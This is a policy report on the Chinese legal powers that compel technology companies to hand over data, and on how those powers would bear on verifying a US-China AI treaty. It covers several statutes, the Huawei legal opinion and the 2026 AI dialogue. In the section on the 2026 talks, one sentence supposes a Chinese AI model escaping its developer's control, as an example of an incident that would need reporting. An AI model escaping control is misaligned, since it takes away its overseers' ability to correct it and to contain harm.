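# Chinese state powers to compel access to technology companies, and what they mean for verifying an AI treaty

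## Why would an AI treaty depend on a state's power over its companies?

Chinese law gives several state bodies the power to make a technology company hand over data, open its premises or give technical help. This report calls that power compelled access. Foreign governments have mostly worried about it as a route for espionage, and it was central to the disputes over Huawei's telecoms equipment and TikTok's user data. Compelled access would also matter if China and the United States ever agreed to limit how they develop artificial intelligence (AI). Each would want verification, meaning some way to check that the other was keeping the agreement, and most of what they would need to check is inside companies.

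No AI treaty with inspections exists, so any account of how one would work in China has to draw on Chinese law and how the state has used it so far, earlier agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, and verification designs that researchers have proposed but no government has adopted.

An AI treaty might forbid anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation without giving notice first. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A foreign government checking compliance would want to know how many of these chips a company has and where they are. It would also want the training logs, which record each run and the computation it used. It might ask to test the finished model, which requires some access to the weights, the numbers that store what the model has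 learned. It would probably also want to interview engineers, who know whether the logs leave out any runs.

Companies hold much of the evidence needed to verify an AI treaty. In China, state-owned telecoms carriers run some data centres, but many of the leading models come from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. In the United States, the evidence belongs to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. A treaty binds states, so a government can guarantee access to this evidence only if it can make the companies provide it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may not cite its internal law to justify breaking a treaty, so a government that promised access and then could not compel a company to provide it would be in breach.

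Nuclear arms control mostly did not depend on a state's power over its companies, because the missiles and bases belonged to the armed forces of the states that signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants, and every member must pass implementing legislation, which is domestic law that turns the state's treaty duties into duties on companies and people. An AI treaty would need something similar in every country with a large AI industry, including the United States. China attracts particular attention because its laws on compelled access are already very broad and outsiders find it hard to see how officials use them.

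### Obtaining, releasing and believing

Evidence about a Chinese training run would have to pass through three steps before it could reassure a rival government.

The Chinese state would first have to obtain the information from the company. If the treaty called for a declaration, a formal statement to the other parties listing every large data centre and training run, officials in Beijing would order developers to report theirs and perhaps send their own inspectors to check. This step would fail if a company refused, concealed a run or had never kept proper records.

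The state would then have to release the information to the inspectorate, meaning the international body or foreign team that carries out inspections. A company's logs don't help a government in Washington verify compliance if they stay in a ministry in Beijing. The state might not release them because its leaders decide that the material is too sensitive, or because the law classes it as secret or restricts its export and nobody has made an exception for the treaty.

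Finally, the rival has to believe what it receives. Logs can be genuine and complete, genuine but missing one run, or entirely false, and a reader may be unable to tell which. Whether the rival believes them depends on whether the inspectorate can test them by some means that the Chinese government does not control.

On-site inspection still requires all three steps, but arranges them differently. China would be the host state, meaning that the inspection would take place on its territory and it would make the arrangements. Its officials would instruct the company to open the building (obtaining), give the inspectors visas and decide which rooms and files they may see (releasing). The inspectors would then go home and try to persuade their governments that what they had seen was genuine (believing).

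Much of the argument about China and AI treaties fails to separate whether a state can obtain information, whether it will release it, and whether other states will believe it. Chinese regulators could know exactly what every developer in the country is training while foreign governments learn nothing. Power over companies can even make the information less credible, since an agency able to make a company give inspectors its true logs may also be able to make it prepare false ones and keep quiet about it. Beijing's power over its companies could therefore make a treaty both easier to carry out and harder to trust. The size of each effect depends on which agency can demand what, how companies respond, and what evidence inspectors could gather without relying on their hosts.

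### The Chinese authorities and the laws they use

Four state bodies matter most for AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online services, data and generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecoms and data-centre businesses and steers industrial policy for chips and computing. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police and also supervises the security of computer networks. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) does intelligence work abroad and counter-intelligence at home, with bureaus in the provinces and larger cities. A treaty that covered chips, data centres, models and staff would involve the responsibilities of all four, and their aims might differ. An industry ministry might welcome an agreement that eased foreign restrictions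 on chips, while a counter-intelligence service would see foreign inspectors as a security risk, even under a treaty.

The Communist Party stands above all of these agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a state regulator and, under another name, the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security formally belong to the State Council, China's cabinet, but they also answer to the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the police, the security services and the courts. Xi also chairs a separate Party commission on national security. A decision by Party leaders could quickly get rival ministries to comply with a treaty, but outsiders would often have no way to learn what the decision was, because Party commissions publish little of what they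 decide.

Written law still matters, and its rank depends on who issues it. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank just below the constitution. The State Council's administrative regulations rank next, such as the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025. Departmental rules from ministries and bodies like the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rank below those. China's best-known AI measure, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, is a departmental rule that the CAC issued jointly with six other bodies.

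Chinese laws outrank ministry rules, which limits what negotiators could promise on a ministry's authority alone. If inspectors needed documents that a law forbids companies to give foreigners, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could not lift the ban with a rule of its own. Either the law would have to let officials approve exceptions, or the legislature would have to change it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress also decides whether to ratify important treaties, so it could both approve the agreement and remove the legal obstacles to it.

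The main statutes, by the date on which each took effect, are:

- 1 November 2014: the Counter-Espionage Law, on help with counter-intelligence investigations (a broader revised version has applied since 1 July 2023)
- 1 July 2015: the National Security Law, with a general duty on organisations and citizens to support security work
- 1 January 2016: the Counter-Terrorism Law, on technical help for police and security agencies, including decryption
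- 1 June 2017: the Cybersecurity Law, on network operators, a term that covers almost every technology company
- 28 June 2017: the National Intelligence Law, on support for intelligence work (amended in April 2018)
- 1 September 2021: the Data Security Law, on official access to data and on its transfer abroad
- 1 November 2021: the Personal Information Protection Law, on data about individuals
- 1 May 2024: the revised State Secrets Law
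- 1 January 2026: amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, which raise fines and add an article on AI

China's legislature did not write these laws with arms control in mind. The statutes on intelligence, policing and network security mainly help the state obtain information, while those on secrets and data transfers mainly restrict its release. No statute can do much to make other states believe what China reports.

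### The US-China talks of 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI repeatedly in 2026 but have not started negotiating inspections. Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced mostly trade arrangements, along with an agreement to improve communication about AI risks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

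China and the United States held their first formal dialogue on AI as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson announced on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The announcement did not name any of the four bodies that would have to obtain anything from a Chinese developer. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to make it a standing dialogue and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. They announced the agreement on 26 September. The next round would be in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the arrangement a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House did not define an incident, as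 Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Even the modest incident channel would depend on the same three steps as a treaty. Suppose a Chinese model escaped its developer's control. The developer would have to tell the government, or the government would have to find out. Officials would then have to decide to warn Washington, and Washington would have to believe that the warning was accurate and complete. The two sides had settled little of this by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. The same article cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical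 information but warned that distrust could slow even that.

The US and China had somewhat different expectations for the November round. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, a topic EconoTimes noted was missing from China's public summary. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three likely topics in a post that appeared as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). These were a shared classification of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI within wider exchanges that would give more countries a voice. The post called for agreement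 on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and how to deal with a side that failed to report. Dealing with a failure to report would require a way to discover incidents the other government had not disclosed, but the post did not propose one.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a separate AI session, and neither does Bessent's description of the trip in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, the commentator Gilad Abiri still referred to the round only as scheduled for that month, in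 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") (2026).

None of these accounts mentions verification. The most specific commitment to come out of Shenzhen, as Bessent described it, was that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He did not mention any way to check it. In the same remarks he called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against them.

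Washington's position is another obstacle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An international inspectorate with access to American laboratories would be hard to reconcile with either statement. Even if Beijing were willing to open its companies to inspection, the current US administration probably would not accept the same in return. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

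## What does the National Intelligence Law oblige companies to do?

One sentence of the National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support the state's intelligence work, and Western governments often cite it when they warn against Chinese technology companies. On the broadest reading, an intelligence agency could use the law to make an AI developer hand over its training logs, and the developer's staff could not tell anyone. Since the legislature passed the law in June 2017, lawyers have disagreed about how much its 32 short articles require.

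### What the articles require and allow

Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) names the agencies that may use the law: the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. Regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China cannot use it themselves, although Article 5 obliges all state bodies to work closely with the intelligence agencies.

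Under Article 2, intelligence work is meant to inform major national decisions, help prevent threats to national security, and serve national interests ranging from state power and territorial integrity to economic and social development. This purpose is broad enough that checking whether a developer had broken an AI treaty would probably qualify as intelligence work if China's leaders wanted it to.

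Article 7, the provision that foreign governments cite, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they know about it. The state promises to protect those who help. The secrecy duty could matter as much to a treaty as the duty to help. For example, an engineer whom intelligence officers had questioned could not lawfully tell treaty inspectors about that conversation.

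Article 14 lets intelligence agencies make specific demands under the general duty. Agencies doing intelligence work "according to law" may call on the relevant state bodies, organisations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request", "demand" or "require", so translations differ in how forceful they make this power sound. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses "request". Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing, uses "demand" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), and Du and Yu (2020) use "require" in their summary of the version amended in April 2018. The choice makes little difference, because Article 7 already obliges the recipient to help.

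Article 10 lets the agencies use whatever methods they need, at home and abroad. Article 11 directs them to collect information about foreign organisations and individuals, and any Chinese partners, whose activities endanger China's security or interests, so that the government can prevent, stop or punish those activities. Foreign treaty inspectors would be an obvious target. An agency that suspected an inspector of spying could cite Article 11 to justify watching that person and Article 14 to ask the company under inspection for help.

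Under Article 16, intelligence officers with approval and the right identification may enter restricted areas, question organisations and individuals, and read or take relevant files, materials and objects. At an AI developer, this could give them access to the server rooms, the training logs and the drives that hold a model's weights. The article does not require a court warrant. Under Article 15, intelligence agencies may also use technical surveillance after "strict approval procedures", which the law does not describe.

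Article 17 allows officers to use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings. If necessary, they may set up their own workplaces and equipment there. Afterwards, they must return or restore everything, pay the appropriate fees and compensate the owner for any loss. The article does not list computers or data, but it does list buildings, so an agency could cite it to install its own equipment in a data centre.

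The law places limits on the agencies. Article 8 requires them to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed or abuse their powers, to use them for personal gain, or to disclose state secrets, trade secrets or personal information. Officers who break these rules face punishment under Article 31. However, Article 26 leaves the agencies to supervise their own staff, and the law creates no outside body to do so.

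Article 27 gives individuals and organisations, including companies, the right to report or accuse officers who overstep their powers. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate. The article does not suspend an agency's demand during the investigation.

Articles 28 and 29 set the penalties. If someone obstructs intelligence work, the intelligence agency may recommend that their employer discipline them, or the police or state security organs may issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. Serious cases can lead to prosecution. The same penalties apply to anyone who leaks state secrets connected with intelligence work. The law sets no fine for companies, so the risk falls on executives and staff.

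### What the law leaves undefined

The law does not define "intelligence", "intelligence work" or "support". Tanner contrasts it with Executive Order 12333, which governs much of American intelligence collection and contains detailed definitions and limits on what agencies may collect about Americans. The Chinese law instead refers to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which Tanner thinks could bring almost any political, economic or technological question within the scope of intelligence work.

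The law also leaves "obstruction" undefined, which matters to a company deciding whether to refuse a demand. Tanner pointed out that Article 28 does not distinguish between obstructing officers and failing to help them. An executive who locked officers out of a server room would clearly be obstructing them, but the law does not settle whether an executive who asked for the demand in writing and then declined it would be too.

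Rules that the State Council issued in 2017 for a related law, the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014, offer a clue to how intelligence officers might read Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law. According to the text on the Ministry of State Security's hotline website, the authorities may punish a person or organisation that refuses to help with counter-espionage if the refusal amounts to intentional obstruction. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) quotes a stricter translation, in which any refusal by someone with a duty to help counts as obstruction. The Chinese wording is conditional, which supports the milder translation, but state security officers would be the first to decide whether a refusal met the condition. An executive could not safely assume that intelligence officers would read Article 28 more generously.

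It is also unclear whether people must answer officers' questions under Article 16. Tanner notes that the law does not give anyone a right to refuse. China's Criminal Procedure Law requires people to answer criminal investigators truthfully, but Tanner could not tell whether the same rule would apply to intelligence inquiries.

The National Intelligence Law contains no procedure for contesting a demand in court. Tanner also found nothing in it about suspending an improper demand, and he thought companies might have to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves. American companies, by contrast, have sued over National Security Letters, which are secret demands for records, and over the confidentiality clauses attached to them. China's Administrative Litigation Law generally allows lawsuits against officials, but it excludes acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs,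 and an agency could argue that the exclusion covers intelligence work.

### Does Article 7 create a duty to spy?

Tanner reads the National Intelligence Law of 2017 as a move from defensive to offensive duties. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 already let officers enter premises, question people and examine records, but it mainly required citizens and organisations to help the state catch foreign spies. The 2017 law also obliges them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence. Tanner was particularly worried that foreign companies in China and their Chinese colleagues might have to give the agencies access or technical support.

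Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who founded the website China Law Translate, doubts that the drafters meant Article 7 to require active information gathering. He also notes that the article carries no penalty of its own.

Some of the law's other articles support Daum's reading. Article 12 deals separately with people and organisations that enter into cooperative relationships with the agencies and take on work for them. That provision would be largely redundant if Article 7 already obliged everyone to collect intelligence. The law's only penalty for failing to help is for obstruction, under Article 28. Obstruction implies some act or refusal in response to an officer, so a company that never volunteers information has not obviously obstructed anyone. Daum's point about penalties applies only to the duty to cooperate, though. Article 29 gives the duty of secrecy some force by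 punishing leaks of state secrets related to intelligence work.

Tanner's argument is stronger when an agency makes a specific demand. Article 14 does not limit such demands to counter-espionage, and Articles 2 and 10 cover intelligence gathering for general policy purposes, inside China and abroad. If officers asked a cloud company for a foreign customer's files, the company would struggle to find an article that let it refuse because the purpose was offensive.

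Much of this disagreement matters little for an AI treaty. A developer would already have the logs of its training runs, so it could help the state check them without spying on anyone. Both readings are compatible with an agency asking for records that a company holds. They differ more over whether the agency could make the company's engineers obtain something new, such as information about a foreign inspector's equipment.

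### Huawei's legal opinion

The most detailed public defence of a narrow reading of the law came from Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a large Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put four of the opinion's claims to other lawyers and analysts.

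Zhong Lun argued that Huawei had no duty to build backdoors, meaning hidden ways into its equipment, because no law lets the authorities demand them. None of the National Intelligence Law's 32 articles mentions backdoors. Lester Ross, a partner in the Beijing office of the American firm WilmerHale, still called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would violate the privacy that China's constitution protects. But Article 14 does not list which kinds of help are permitted or forbidden, so that exception depends on how officials interpret words such as "necessary" and "according to law".

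The opinion also relied on Articles 8 and 19, which protect companies' lawful interests. Yang replied that the authorities routinely ask technology companies for data against their commercial interests and those of their customers. A partner at another Chinese firm, who asked not to be named, told her that a company in Huawei's position has no way to litigate in China. The safeguard therefore works only if the agency chooses to observe it or its superiors make it.

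Zhong Lun's third claim was that the law does not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and employees. Its fourth was that, in counter-terrorism and counter-espionage, officials may demand help only for clear and specific goals. Yang replied that China has interpreted national security broadly enough to investigate charity staff and Chinese employees of foreign news organisations.

Some critics questioned the opinion's independence. Huawei told the British parliament that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed it. According to Yang, Clifford Chance thought the analysis was sound but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, by Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China, quotes a disclaimer in the review that it was not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Sinopsis also objected that Chen Jihong, who co-wrote the opinion, was a Communist Party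 member whom the Party had honoured as an outstanding lawyer. Party membership alone proves little, since the Party has about 100 million members. Sinopsis' better argument is that Chinese lawyers who openly contradict the Party risk disbarment or prison, so a Chinese firm could hardly have published the opposite conclusion.

Others disputed the legal analysis itself. According to the blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* (2019), Donald Clarke, then a George Washington University professor specialising in Chinese law, found the opinion unconvincing and wrote a rebuttal of more than ten pages. The post also quotes Clarke acknowledging that Jacques deLisle, a China specialist at the University of Pennsylvania Law School, had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei. In a paper for the German parliament, Pieke (2019), then director of the Mercator Institute for China Studies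 in Berlin, criticised Huawei's analysis for omitting the 2015 National Security Law, which he considered the key part of the framework. That law separately requires companies to support security work, so they would still have that duty even if the intelligence law were read narrowly.

The FCC rejected Huawei's interpretation in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order that barred the use of federal subsidies to buy Huawei's equipment. The FCC reasoned that the law is vague on the points where a narrow reading would need it to be specific, that Huawei's interpretation could not bind the Chinese government, and that the law would pose a risk even if a more benign interpretation were possible. This may be a sensible way to decide whose equipment to subsidise, but it is a judgement about risk and does not establish what the law requires.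 The order is also less independent as a legal authority than it appears, because its article-by-article reading relies on Tanner and on a Swedish law firm, Mannheimer Swartling.

The narrow reading is weakest for the evidence needed to verify an AI treaty. Several lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse to hand over data stored in China. One of them, Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi law firm, said the company could not refuse. A developer's logs and weights would usually be in China, and an order to hand them over would not require a backdoor.

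### Which companies does the law cover?

Neither Article 7 nor Article 14 of the final text uses the word "enterprises". In the draft that the legislature published on 16 May 2017, the equivalent of Article 7 listed state organs, armed forces, political parties, social organisations, enterprises, public institutions and citizens. The final version has only "any organisation or citizen".

Tanner inferred from the change that the drafters had been forced to soften the law, although he doubted that this would help companies much in practice, since officers could still approach employees as individual citizens. Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) drew the opposite conclusion, that the drafters had replaced a specific list with a broad term that covers everything on it.

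Mannheimer Swartling's interpretation fits the wording better. The 2015 National Security Law refers to "enterprises, institutions and other social organizations", which treats a company as one kind of organisation. Article 24 of the intelligence law, on resettling people who have helped the agencies, mentions state-owned enterprises, so the drafters named a type of company when they wanted to single one out. The Chinese government doesn't seem to think that companies are exempt either. In March 2019 the vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, answered American accusations about Chinese companies by saying that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work, but that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad.

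According to Mannheimer Swartling's analysis, the National Intelligence Law covers every company established in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign groups. It does not reach a foreign parent, which has a different nationality and which the subsidiary has no power to direct. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned American companies that Chinese security laws may also compel their Chinese employees to assist intelligence work. A treaty inspectorate would face the same risk if it hired Chinese interpreters or technicians.

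Whether the law applies outside China is more contested. Mannheimer Swartling identified three ways it might affect a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The law contains no geographical limit, so Chinese authorities could claim that it applies to the whole corporate group. It also applies to Chinese citizens as individuals, including those who work for the subsidiary. Finally, the parent company could use its ordinary powers as owner to instruct the subsidiary or replace its managers.

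The first of these routes is the least certain. The law sets no geographical limit, but that does not prove the drafters intended it to apply worldwide, and international law normally allows a state to regulate foreign subsidiaries only in limited cases. Mannheimer Swartling worked from an English translation and expressly did not interpret the law within China's legal system, so its report shows which readings the wording allows rather than how a Chinese official or court would apply it. The FCC went further and concluded that the law could reasonably permit Chinese agencies to compel Huawei's American subsidiary. It cited Article 11 for the agencies' power to operate abroad, but that power is in Article 10, and neither article mentions the duties of companies abroad.

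Chinese officials could obtain data held abroad through a parent company in China, without claiming that Chinese law applies abroad. If a Chinese developer trained a model in a rented data centre in another country, its engineers in China could probably access the logs, and officials could ask the parent for them. The host country's privacy or security laws might forbid the transfer, in which case the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. Paul Haswell, a partner at Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, told Yang that the question of territory was "a red herring", because a company that refused the Chinese state would face consequences regardless of the law.

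### What state security officers may inspect and copy

The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is more specific than the National Intelligence Law about how state security officers obtain evidence. Article 25 lets them inspect the electronic equipment and facilities of individuals and organisations, and related programs and tools. Article 26 lets them read and obtain documents, data, materials and objects, which can mean copying a company's files. The people and organisations concerned must cooperate. Officers need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above, and may not take more than the task requires.

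Under Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023), telecoms operators, internet service providers and delivery companies must give necessary support when state security organs investigate espionage. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would presumably count as internet service providers. Article 43 lets officers enter relevant premises after showing their work certificates. Under the Cybersecurity Law, almost every technology company has a similar duty to provide technical support.

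At a data centre, these powers would let officers examine the servers and the software that schedules training runs, and copy the logs. They could then compare the logs with the machines that produced them, which is roughly what a treaty inspector would want to do. But the law grants these powers for counter-espionage, and an undeclared training run is not espionage, so officers would need to suspect spying or rely on another law. They might suspect spying because foreign inspectors were present, particularly since the 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage to cover more kinds of data.

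The Counter-Espionage Law also gives companies a little more legal protection, because a person or organisation that the state security organs have punished can ask for an administrative review and then sue. But this does not let a company ask a judge to block an inspection in advance, and by the time a case reached court, the officers would have had the data for months.

### Secrecy and the lack of courts

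Nigel Cory, a trade and data-policy consultant, thinks the exact wording of the duty matters less than the absence of any outside check on the officials who enforce it. He made this argument on 30 April 2026 in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises Congress. The central problem, in his view, is that Chinese companies have extensive duties to classify and protect data and to seek approval before moving it, while the state has almost unlimited discretion to access it. No independent court can review that access, and no rule requires anyone to disclose it. "That opacity is itself the problem," he wrote, and he does not think a company can solve it by improving its own compliance.

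Cory is mainly concerned with Chinese companies that hold data about people in other countries. He accepts that public evidence cannot show whether Beijing is deliberately using these companies to collect the data. But he thinks this uncertainty matters less than it seems, because the state could demand the data at any time and outsiders would not find out.

His claim that the state faces no comparable constraints is a little too strong if he means constraints of any kind. The intelligence law forbids abuses of power, and the Counter-Espionage Law requires senior approval for inspections. Those rules may well restrain a junior officer who wants to look through a company's files without good reason. They protect much less against a demand that senior officials have approved, and foreigners cannot check how often anyone enforces them. The contrast with the United States is also partly one of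 degree. American agencies can make secret demands too, but companies there can challenge both the demand and the secrecy before a judge.

Under an AI treaty, the lack of court involvement and public disclosure would make it harder for foreign inspectors to detect false records. If an intelligence agency ordered a developer to remove a training run from its logs, the developer would risk punishment by revealing the order, and inspectors would have no court filings or published counts of government demands to check for signs of it.

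## What can police and regulators demand under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law?

The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law let Chinese police and regulators inspect technology companies' computer systems, demand technical help and obtain data, and both set fines for companies that refuse. These powers are more routine than those in the National Intelligence Law, and the two laws are clearer about which agency may use them and for what purpose. That clarity about purpose could be a problem for an AI treaty, because neither law mentions checking whether a company has complied with an international agreement.

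The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law renumbered most of its articles, so what older commentary calls Article 28 is now Article 30.

### Technical help, logs and inspections

The Cybersecurity Law places most of its duties on network operators, which Article 78 (old 76) defines as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. A network is a system of computers and related equipment that handles information. A company that trains a model on its own cluster of AI chips is therefore a network operator even if it never releases the model. If it rents the chips, the cloud company that owns them is also a network operator.

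Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law (formerly Article 28) requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, does not define technical support or set out a procedure for requesting it. At an AI developer, this support could plausibly include giving officers an account on the training cluster or extracting records they could not find themselves.

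Article 30 is narrower than Article 14 of the intelligence law. It does not apply to ordinary citizens, military intelligence cannot use it, and officers can use it only for national security or to investigate a crime. Training a model without telling anyone is not in itself a crime in China, but if the legislation implementing a treaty made it one, the police could investigate it under Article 30 without new powers.

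Article 23 (old 21) requires network operators to record how their networks are running and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant network logs for at least six months. Unlike training logs, these typically record connections, logins and faults. They could still help an inspector, because thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks might leave traces in them. But a company could finish a training run in January and legally delete the logs in August, so an inspectorate that visited once a year might find nothing. A treaty would need to require longer retention, and probably to specify what the logs must contain.

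Article 10 (old 9) also places a general duty on companies to accept official supervision. Article 51 (old 49) requires network operators to cooperate with lawful inspections by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other relevant departments. Article 58 (old 56) lets provincial or higher authorities summon a company's legal representative or the person in charge for a talk if they discover a fairly serious security risk or an incident. The company must then make the changes the authorities require.

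Extra duties apply to operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks whose failure could severely harm national security or the public interest. Article 40 (old 38) requires them to test their security at least once a year and submit the results, and Article 41 (old 39) allows the CAC to arrange spot checks. The law lists telecoms and information services among the covered sectors, so a state carrier's data centre might qualify. Outsiders often cannot tell whether one does, because the government does not publish a list of these operators.

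Under Article 32 (old 30), the CAC and other departments may use information they obtain through their cybersecurity duties only to protect cybersecurity, which the law defines as keeping networks stable and protecting the integrity, secrecy and availability of data. Counting the chips in a data centre to check a treaty declaration does not fit that definition well, and passing the count to a foreign inspectorate fits it even less. It is unclear how far the restriction binds the police, who could argue that it does not cover what they learn under Article 30, because that article concerns national security and crime. Officials who break the rule face internal discipline under Article 75 (old 73).

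Article 70, formerly part of Article 69, penalizes companies that refuse or obstruct a lawful inspection, or withhold technical support from the police or state security agencies. The authorities first order the company to correct this. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, they fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), and fine the managers and other staff directly responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each. CSET's translation omits this article, apparently by mistake, but it appears in a 2026 Japanese translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

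A large developer could easily afford such a fine. Its executives would probably worry more about Article 76 (formerly Article 74), which allows public-order penalties or prosecution if the same conduct also breaks other laws.

### Higher fines, but not for refusing

The 2025 amendments greatly increased the fines for failing to protect a network. The old maximum was 100,000 yuan for an ordinary network operator and 1 million yuan for an operator of critical infrastructure, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026).

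Under the new Article 61 (old 59), an ordinary company that neglects its duties, including the duty to keep logs, receives a warning and an order to fix the problem, and may be fined up to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to fix the problem, or its neglect does harm, the maximum fine rises to 500,000 yuan. Severe consequences, such as a large data leak, can bring a fine of up to 2 million yuan, and exceptionally severe consequences up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The paragraph that sets this top fine covers both ordinary companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and mentions the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions only as an example. The Library of Congress, however, treats the top fine as applying only to critical infrastructure.

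Individual employees also risk more. Cory told the US-China commission that liability now extends to all directly responsible staff, with personal fines of up to 1 million yuan. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News (2026) that responsibility used to rest with platforms, companies and particular job positions, and now rests with individuals as well. An engineer who could be fined that much has a reason to keep proper logs even if the company would prefer not to.

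None of this changed the penalty for refusing an inspection or withholding technical help. The text of the amending decision, in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, shows that legislators moved one item of old Article 69, on ignoring official orders about banned content, to a new article with heavier penalties and left the items on inspections and technical help unchanged. A platform that ignores an order to delete banned content can now be fined 10 million yuan and lose its business licence, while one that refuses to help state security officers can be fined at most 500,000 yuan and cannot lose its licence under Article 70.

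The twentyfold difference in fines is not a reliable measure of how much China's leaders care about censorship relative to access to companies. They may have seen no need for a heavier fine for refusing access because companies rarely refuse outright, but the legislative committee's report on the draft does not explain the difference.

The amendments also added the law's first article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It puts no duty on companies, so officials could not use it alone to demand a training log. But because AI supervision is now part of the Cybersecurity Law, the CAC could argue that using information about a dangerous training run serves cybersecurity and is therefore compatible with Article 32. I'm not aware of any official who has made that argument.

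Article 77 (formerly 75) now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, where previously it covered only attacks and similar acts against critical infrastructure. If the consequences are severe, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments can freeze the assets of the foreigners responsible. Cory thinks the new wording could apply to foreign cloud and data analytics companies that process China-related data anywhere in the world. It could also apply to foreign contractors who probed a Chinese data centre's network to check compliance with a treaty, unless the treaty protected them.

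### Data for the police and state security

The Data Security Law applies to almost anyone who holds data, which it defines as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. A model's weights, its training logs and an engineer's paper notebook would all count as data.

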